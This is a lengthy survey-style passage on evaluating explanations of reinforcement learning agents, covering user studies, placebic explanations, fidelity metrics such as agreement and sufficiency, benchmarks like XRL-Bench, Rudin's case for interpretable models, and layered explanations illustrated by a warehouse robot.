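| Explanation | Share of answers given with confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar training episode | 68% | 57% |
| Summary and chart of expected rewards | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 55% | 28% |
| SARFA saliency map | 47% | 24% |

Participants were confident in more than half of their answers about the sentences, but these answers were hardly more accurate than guesses. When they were "very confident", they were right only 20.8% of the time.

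That figure comes from 48 answers, of which ten were correct, compared with the 12 expected from guessing. High confidence was therefore no sign of a correct answer, but the sample is too small to show that the most confident answers were worse than the rest. Towers and colleagues write that accuracy fell with each increase in confidence for the sentences, but their numbers don't quite show this. Accuracy was between 28.6% and 29.7% at the three middle levels, and was much higher only for the nine "very unconfident" answers, at 55.6%.

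Confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was correct with the clips, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones. A developer could reasonably give more weight to a confident judgement based on a clip, but not to one based on a sentence or a saliency map.

### How far the result goes

The study covers one game and four agents, and each participant answered only four questions per method. Towers and colleagues say they would ask more questions if they ran the study again. They also note that the agents sometimes played badly, which makes their goals harder to infer.

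Participants had to pass comprehension questions at the start, but there were no attention checks later, and several said the task or the explanations confused them. People who spent more time on the questions tended to be more accurate (r = 0.325). Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, but with 100 participants it is unlikely to be due to chance. It may have arisen because some people rushed through without reading the explanations, which would have lowered the scores for all four methods.

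The participants may also have been the wrong audience. The researchers present goal identification as a simulation of debugging, which is a developer's job, but recruited members of the public. Developers would probably have done better with the reward charts.

The choice of test favours some of the methods. SARFA and the sentences explain a single action, while the clips and reward summaries cover what happens afterwards, which is more relevant to a goal. The low score for SARFA therefore doesn't contradict Puri and colleagues' finding that its maps helped people solve chess puzzles. Towers and colleagues had also developed the two most successful methods in earlier work.

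It is also unclear how much the search for a similar moment contributed, because the study had no group that watched randomly chosen clips of the same agent. Such clips might have revealed the agent's goal just as well.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People can also be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing. Psychologists call such explanations "placebic", after the placebo in medicine. An example is "The robot took the long aisle because it calculated that this was the best route."

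Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested the effect of placebic explanations on 189 people. The task did not involve reinforcement learning. Participants chose the age at which people in made-up scenarios should claim their US Social Security pensions to receive the highest total payout. They practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answer after each one. A third of the participants saw only the answer, a third also got a placebic explanation, and a third got an "actionable" explanation with new information about how the best age depends on the circumstances. Everyone then answered ten more scenarios without help.

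The group given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group given placebic explanations, which contain no useful information (p = .0025), and earned larger bonuses for accuracy (p = .0075). The placebic group did no better than the group without explanations. Yet people rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying, so satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in usefulness.

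The advantage of actionable explanations over no explanation was less clear. The group that received them earned significantly larger bonuses than the group that received none (p = .0362), but the difference in error was not significant (p = .0733). The researchers wrote the explanations by hand to match a known formula, which probably made them clearer than most explanations of a neural network.

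Explanations can also improve understanding without raising people's ratings. In Huber and colleagues' study of counterfactual Pac-Man screens, participants who saw the better counterfactuals understood the agents about twice as well as the control group but were no more satisfied. By contrast, people preferred SySLLM's text summaries to clips but were not significantly better at identifying agents with them. Pierson's *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance* found that people's reported trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with how well they performed.

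The timing of ratings may also matter. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Ratings collected before a test may therefore partly reflect an illusion of understanding.

A high rating is not evidence that people have learned anything from an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting ratings alongside test results, because people may not use an explanation they dislike, and because a mismatch between confidence and accuracy is a warning sign.

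### Designing a fair test

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group without explanations, which shows how well people do by guessing or using common sense. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, for instance, most of the control group predicted some of the agent's moves correctly. Gyevnar and Towers suggest a sentence that names the agent's next action as an alternative baseline. By that standard, the 28.7% in the Pac-Man study is the baseline, and the saliency maps scored below it.

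A control group can also reveal a bias. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, people gave an agent feedback and then judged whether the resulting update had improved it. They tended to assume that it had. Someone who assumes this will judge every helpful update correctly without understanding it, so a fair test has to include harmful updates too. The study compared no demonstration with three kinds of clips. Clips chosen to highlight informative differences between the old and new policies significantly improved people's ability to tell helpful updates from harmful ones.

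A placebic explanation is a stricter control than no explanation because it separates the effect of the content from the effect of having something to read. The trial by Cruz and colleagues did not include one.

Participants should also resemble the intended readers. Experts in that trial rated Q-value sentences far higher than non-experts did, so studying only one group would have given misleading results about the other. This is a particular problem when researchers test explanations for the public on computer science students, or test debugging tools on the public.

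A task that tests an explanation should require people to use the explanation, not just copy from it. For example, people who did well with Septon and colleagues' reward bars could read the answer off the chart, but might still have been unable to predict what the agent would do.

Finding a fault is a better task in this respect, as long as the explanation doesn't name the fault. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson and colleagues asked people to identify the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own laser cannon. People identified it significantly more often with generated counterfactual screens than without them (p = .0011). A simpler method that looks up a similar existing screen also helped (p = .0009), so this study gives little reason to think people need generated images to find such a fault.

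Even this task may be too easy. Huber and colleagues point out that people can find the flaw without understanding the agent's strategy, by looking for an object that the agent ignores. They therefore trained their Pac-Man agents on different rewards and asked people which objects mattered most to each agent.

Their study has other strengths. They registered their plan in advance, calculated how many people they needed, paid bonuses for correct answers, and required people to pass a quiz on the game's rules before continuing. But the way they excluded participants may have favoured their own method. Each group began with 30 people, and the researchers removed anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, wrote nonsense or finished much too quickly. The first rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no counterfactuals. That group kept all 30 people, while the older method's group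 kept 28 and the new method's group kept 23. If the people who skipped the counterfactuals were less careful in general, the new method's group ended up with more attentive participants, which could explain part of its higher score.

Studies would also be easier to compare if they used the same tests. *RACCER* (2023) reuses the design of Huber and colleagues' study to compare its counterfactuals with theirs. Most researchers still invent their own task, so readers can rarely tell whether a higher score in one paper reflects a better explanation or an easier question.

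## Fidelity and the cost of simplifying

A program can measure fidelity without human participants by comparing an explanation with the agent over thousands of states. The usual measures are how often a surrogate model picks the agent's action, how much reward it collects in the agent's place, whether altering the features or moments the explanation marks as important changes the agent's behaviour, and how much the explanation changes when the state changes slightly.

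### Agreement and reward

For surrogate policies, Qian and colleagues use a formula by Li, Siddique and Cao that counts matching actions over a set of states S:

agreement = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1[surrogate's action in s = agent's action in s]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. To measure reward, the tester lets the surrogate act and divides its average return by the agent's. A surrogate can play well without describing its agent accurately. The RoadRunner tree, for example, outscored its agent but agreed with it on only 54.7% of states. *xSRL* (2024) scores how closely an explanation matches the agent's actions and, separately, its estimates of risk and task reward.

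Both measures can miss an obvious failure. Suppose someone is in the short aisle on 5% of the warehouse robot's visits to the junction. The rule "always take the short aisle" then agrees with the robot 95% of the time. It also keeps about 99% of the expected reward:

- Robot: 0.95 × 7.8 + 0.05 × 6.3 ≈ 7.73
- Rule: 0.95 × 7.8 + 0.05 × 5.0 = 7.66

But the rule is wrong whenever the robot takes the detour, which is when a worker would ask why. The two-leaf tree adds only one test and always matches what the robot does.

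### Which states the test includes

Overall disagreement is a weighted average over groups of states:

disagreement = Σ (share of test states in group k) × (disagreement within group k)

For the rule, this is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If half of the test states had someone in the aisle, agreement would fall to 50%, even though neither the robot nor the rule had changed.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) reports a similar effect with a neural network that classified points on a plane. Burger chose 50 points where the network was undecided and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the point the surrogate was meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the test samples fell that close, so they had little effect on the average.

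Burger suggests also comparing the surrogate with a simple reference guess:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement / reference's disagreement)

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than the reference scores 0. If the reference always predicts the robot's most common action, "always take the short aisle" scores 0 and the two-leaf tree scores 1. These scores describe the difference much better than 95% and 100% do.

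Neither score can detect a difference that never shows up in the test states. Milani and colleagues warn that a surrogate learns only from the states in the recorded runs and may fail in new ones. If everyone in the test states wears a yellow vest, for example, the rules "avoid people" and "avoid yellow vests" get the same agreement score. A developer could create states that separate the two rules, but random changes often produce impossible ones. When Burger added random noise to census records, about 73% of the results were impossible, mostly because of negative capital gains or losses. Removing the vest from one picture and leaving the person would be more useful.

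Agreement also doesn't show that a surrogate relies on the same features as the original model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that language models can make matching predictions while relying on different inputs. In another of Burger's experiments, shuffling features among the sampled records changed the surrogate's most important feature in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when drawing a new sample. The fit to the original model hardly changed, so two surrogates with the same fidelity score could give a reader different reasons.

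### Altering the important parts

A saliency map doesn't choose actions, so it has no agreement score. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common alternative, which is to disturb a fixed number of features or moments that the explanation ranks highest and see how much the agent's performance changes:

fidelity = |usual return − return after the disturbance|

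If an explanation ranks moments by importance, the tester can check the ranking by replacing the agent's actions at those moments with random ones. A random action at the occupied junction would lower the robot's return more than one on open floor, so a good explanation should rank the junction higher. But the test measures effect on return, not influence on the agent's choice. If both aisles were equally good, a feature could determine the robot's route without affecting its return.

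Other tests look at the probability of a single decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them, including these two:

sufficiency = P(decision | everything) − P(decision | only the named features)

comprehensiveness = P(decision | everything) − P(decision | everything except the named features)

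Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better. The third test, infidelity, checks whether the importance scores predict how much the output changes when the input changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

The tests can conflict when two people are in the short aisle. Suppose the robot takes the long aisle with probability 0.79 whether either person or both are there, and an explanation names only the first person. Deleting the second person leaves the probability at 0.79, so the sufficiency score is 0, which is ideal. Deleting only the first person also leaves it at 0.79, so the comprehensiveness score is 0 too, the same as for an explanation that names nothing important.

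Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting in which people use the explanation must justify the choice of test. A worker who wants to know what was enough to cause the detour needs a sufficient reason. A manager who wants to clear the aisle needs a comprehensive one, because moving one person would change nothing.

### Rankings in XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, combine six games, trained agents and seven feature-attribution methods in a benchmark with five scores.

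| Score | Test | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Set the important features to zero and count how often the action stays the same | Lower |
| AUM | Do the same with the unimportant features | Higher |
| PGI | Add a little noise to the important features and measure the change in the output | Higher |
| PGU | Do the same with the unimportant features | Lower |
| RIS | Change the state slightly and measure how much the explanation changes | Lower |

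With f as the agent's output, x as the state and x′ as the altered state, the formulas for PGI and RIS are:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

RIS = largest value of (relative change in explanation / relative change in state)

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the score. In a moon-landing game, two methods almost swapped places:

| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 (1st) | 0.693 (1st) | 5.258 (5th) | 4.895 (5th) |
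| TabularLIME | 0.323 (5th) | 0.472 (5th) | 6.179 (1st) | 3.755 (1st) |

TabularSHAP trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees. Xiong and colleagues, who developed it, attribute its average results on PGI and PGU to the uncertainty that noise introduces. Setting features to zero also causes problems, because the meaning of zero depends on the feature. For the warehouse robot, zero people means an empty aisle, while a battery level of zero is an emergency.

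The comparison was also uneven. Xiong and colleagues ranked each method's features by raw score and by absolute value, then kept the better result. SARFA and the blur method give only positive scores, so their two rankings were the same.

Flappy Bird has the same imbalance as the warehouse. The agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so the rule "never flap" would agree with it about 91% of the time, even though the bird would fall to the ground. Technical explanations can also be unfaithful. For six of the seven methods, zeroing the features rated important changed the agent's action less often than zeroing those rated unimportant.

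RIS measures stability, which is easy to confuse with fidelity. An explanation that always gave the same reason would get a perfect score of 0, whatever the agent did. If a person taking a single step makes the robot change aisles, a faithful explanation has to change too.

### Testing sentences against the agent

Explanations in words need a different test because they have no list of scores to rank. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with three agents that play Crafter. One is rewarded for finding diamonds, one is rewarded for collecting items, and one is penalised for attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model writes five predictions of what the agent would do after a specific change to the state. A program then makes each change and runs the agent. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions.

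| How a language model wrote the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| With tools such as Shapley values | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| With tools, then general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| With tools, then tests of specific claims on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

An explanation's fluency didn't indicate whether it was faithful, and asking the model to reflect on its draft barely helped. Testing the draft's claims helped more, but used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the version with tools alone. Part of the gain may come from the similarity between the method and the benchmark, since both change the state and observe what the agent does. No people took part, so the study doesn't show that readers would understand the agent better.

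The same researchers also used three familiar datasets, on diabetes, credit and reoffending. The language model without tools scored highest on these, at 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. It could probably predict what any sensible classifier would do, which is another reason to test explanations on agents with unusual goals.

### False statements and omissions

The predictions in the Crafter benchmark come from the explanation itself, so an explanation can score well by making a few safe claims. How much it covers has to be measured separately. *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes soundness, telling nothing but the truth, from completeness, telling the whole truth.

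| Statement about the robot | Visits it covers | Correct on those visits |
|---|---|---|
| "It always takes the short aisle." | 100% | 95% |
| "It takes the long aisle if someone is in the short one." | 5% | 100% |
| "It takes the short aisle unless someone is in it, and then it takes the long one." | 100% | 100% |

The first statement covers every visit, but it is false in the cases where someone would ask about the detour. The second is incomplete but sound, and it fully answers that question.

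Kulesza and colleagues found that the completeness of an explanation mattered more than its soundness for how well people understood an intelligent agent. People also found more complete explanations more worth the effort of reading. But a small falsehood can still be dangerous. If a robot avoids only people wearing vests, telling a visitor without one that "the robot avoids people" could put them at risk.

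### Where simplifying loses information

Selecting causes usually makes an explanation less complete. For example, "The robot took the long aisle to reduce the risk of a collision" is true but leaves out the longer trip and the slightly lower delivery value. Selecting the wrong cause, such as the person instead of the vest, makes the explanation unsound.

Grouping details into concepts can also introduce errors. "Someone in the short aisle" covers both a person two metres away and one at the far end. If the robot takes the detour only for people within 15 metres, the two-leaf tree is wrong whenever the person is further away. Changing the test to "someone within 15 metres" fixes this and adds only a few words, so a better concept can improve fidelity while keeping the explanation almost as simple.

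Putting the content into words doesn't have to lose information, as the sentence version of the two-leaf tree shows. It does when the words are vaguer than the numbers, as when "dangerous" replaces a one-in-ten chance of a collision. Words can also add claims, such as that the robot is "afraid" of hitting someone. Researchers often select, group and reword at the same time, so it is easy to blame these losses on plain language.

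### The best fidelity within a limit

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, treats simplicity as part of the search for an explanation. It looks for a simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the disagreement between g and the original model f near the case in question, π defines "near", and Ω is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree.

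Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, instead sets a limit k on complexity and defines the trade-off as the lowest error possible within that limit:

ε(k) = lowest error of any explanation with complexity k or less

Raising the complexity limit can never increase the lowest possible error, because every simpler explanation is still allowed. If we measure complexity by the number of tests and the robot responds to anyone in the short aisle, the lowest error at the junction is 5% with no tests and 0% with one. Further tests would make the explanation longer without making it more faithful.

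Rao measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. Under this measure, an explanation much simpler than the model provably gives a different output on at least one input. If their outputs always matched, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

This is the strongest case that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it has limits. The one input may be a state that the agent never meets. A network with millions of weights may compute a simple function, and Rao proves that such a function has an exact explanation of the same complexity. The shortest program is generally impossible to compute, and it could be harder to read than a longer one with familiar names and steps.

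Someone can also avoid the trade-off by explaining only part of the system, since an exact account of the junction can be much shorter than one of the whole warehouse. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that faithfulness and simplicity don't conflict when the model is simple enough to be its own explanation.

Explanations can also be worse than the trade-off requires, because finding the best one is hard. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) shows that the smallest set of relevant inputs is, in the worst case, hard even to approximate. So when a method produces a poor explanation, a better one of the same length may still exist.

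### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the opaque model, so a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, readers can't tell when it is wrong.

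Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data have meaningful features. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors but is no more accurate than a three-rule model based on age and past crimes. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

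*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites Rudin's proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why requiring readability reduces accuracy in some cases and not in others. They divide a classifier's error into two parts:

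error = lowest error possible for this type of model + extra error from learning on limited data

If developers consider only the readable models of a given type, the error of the best available model can't get smaller, because they have fewer models to choose from. The error from fitting accidental patterns in the data can get smaller, because a smaller set of models leaves less room to fit them. Total error can therefore rise or fall. In reinforcement learning, a simulator can often supply much more data, so this advantage of readable models is probably smaller. Kohler and colleagues' mixed results are consistent with this trade-off, since simple policies did well in some games but none solved Seaquest.

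Rudin's argument is convincing for the warehouse junction. If the two-leaf tree makes the right choice every time and its detector for people is reliable, the robot should run the tree. The argument is weaker for a robot that navigates by camera images, because Rudin's main examples are classifiers whose features already have names.

The claim that explanations must be wrong also applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A recorded clip or the result of a single test, such as "without the person, the robot takes the short aisle", can be accurate even if it doesn't predict all of the agent's other actions.

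Copying an opaque model may also be a poor way to get a readable one. In *"Faithful to What?"*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that simple surrogates could closely match a network's predictions and still lose its advantage over simpler models. Some surrogates did worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

### Fidelity and readability by method

If readability always cost fidelity, the most technical methods would be the most faithful. The main methods don't follow this pattern.

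| Method | Match with the agent | Ease of reading for a layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values and reward bars | Close for agents that choose by these numbers | Low |
| Blur saliency maps | Doubtful, since randomising the output layer changed them little | Easy to look at but hard to interpret |
| Small tree that the agent runs | Exact | High if the features have familiar names |
| Surrogate tree | Varies and needs measuring | High if the tree is small and its features have familiar names |
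| Clips of behaviour | Exact for what they show, but the selection can mislead | High, though viewers have to infer the reasons |
| Generated counterfactual screens | Often wrong unless someone runs the agent on them | High |
| Causal graphs | Describe the environment more than the agent | Fairly high |
| Rationales | Need not match the agent's reasons | High |
| Summaries by language models | Vary and need testing | High |

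A small tree that the agent runs can be both faithful and readable, while a blur saliency map can be neither. Rationales are readable but may be unfaithful, and Q-values are faithful but hard to read. The table also shows why a method's form is a poor guide to its fidelity. A rationale and a sentence based on the two-leaf tree could use the same words, but only the sentence based on the tree has a known connection to the policy.

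### Explanations in layers

One way to serve different readers is to start with a sentence and let them open more detail. Cheng and colleagues recommend accounts of an agent's strategy for users, and detailed explanations that help find design flaws for developers. A layered explanation of the detour could give both groups the same facts:

1. The robot took the long aisle because someone was in the short one.
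2. The long aisle takes more time but has a lower expected cost from collisions.
3. The long aisle is worth 6.3 points and the short one 5.0, with the three terms behind each total.
4. When a developer removes the person from the state, the robot takes the short aisle.

The opening sentence can be incomplete because the layers below it give the rest, but it has to be sound because many readers will stop there. If the robot responds only to yellow vests, the numbers in the third layer won't correct the mistake in the first. The test in the fourth layer won't either, because removing the person also removes the vest. To correct the mistake, the developer would have to run the test with only the vest removed, then rewrite the opening sentence.

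A true explanation can still mislead, because people infer things it doesn't state. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* and propose pairing explanations to prevent it. For example, a worker who reads that the robot took a detour around someone might assume that it would also stop for a person who stepped in front of it. If nobody has tested whether it would stop, a warning that this is untested belongs next to the opening sentence, rather than in a more detailed layer.

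Layered explanations also have drawbacks. Anderson and colleagues' participants found reward bars mentally demanding, and those who also saw saliency maps ran out of time most often. Opening the details one at a time might reduce this load, but Anderson and colleagues showed the displays together, so they didn't test this. Ehsan and colleagues found that people can also trust numbers more than they should, so a reader might trust the opening sentence more just because there are numbers below it. A fair test would compare the layered version with the sentence alone and with all the details at once. It would also include some explanations with a false opening sentence, to see whether readers use the lower layers to catch the error.
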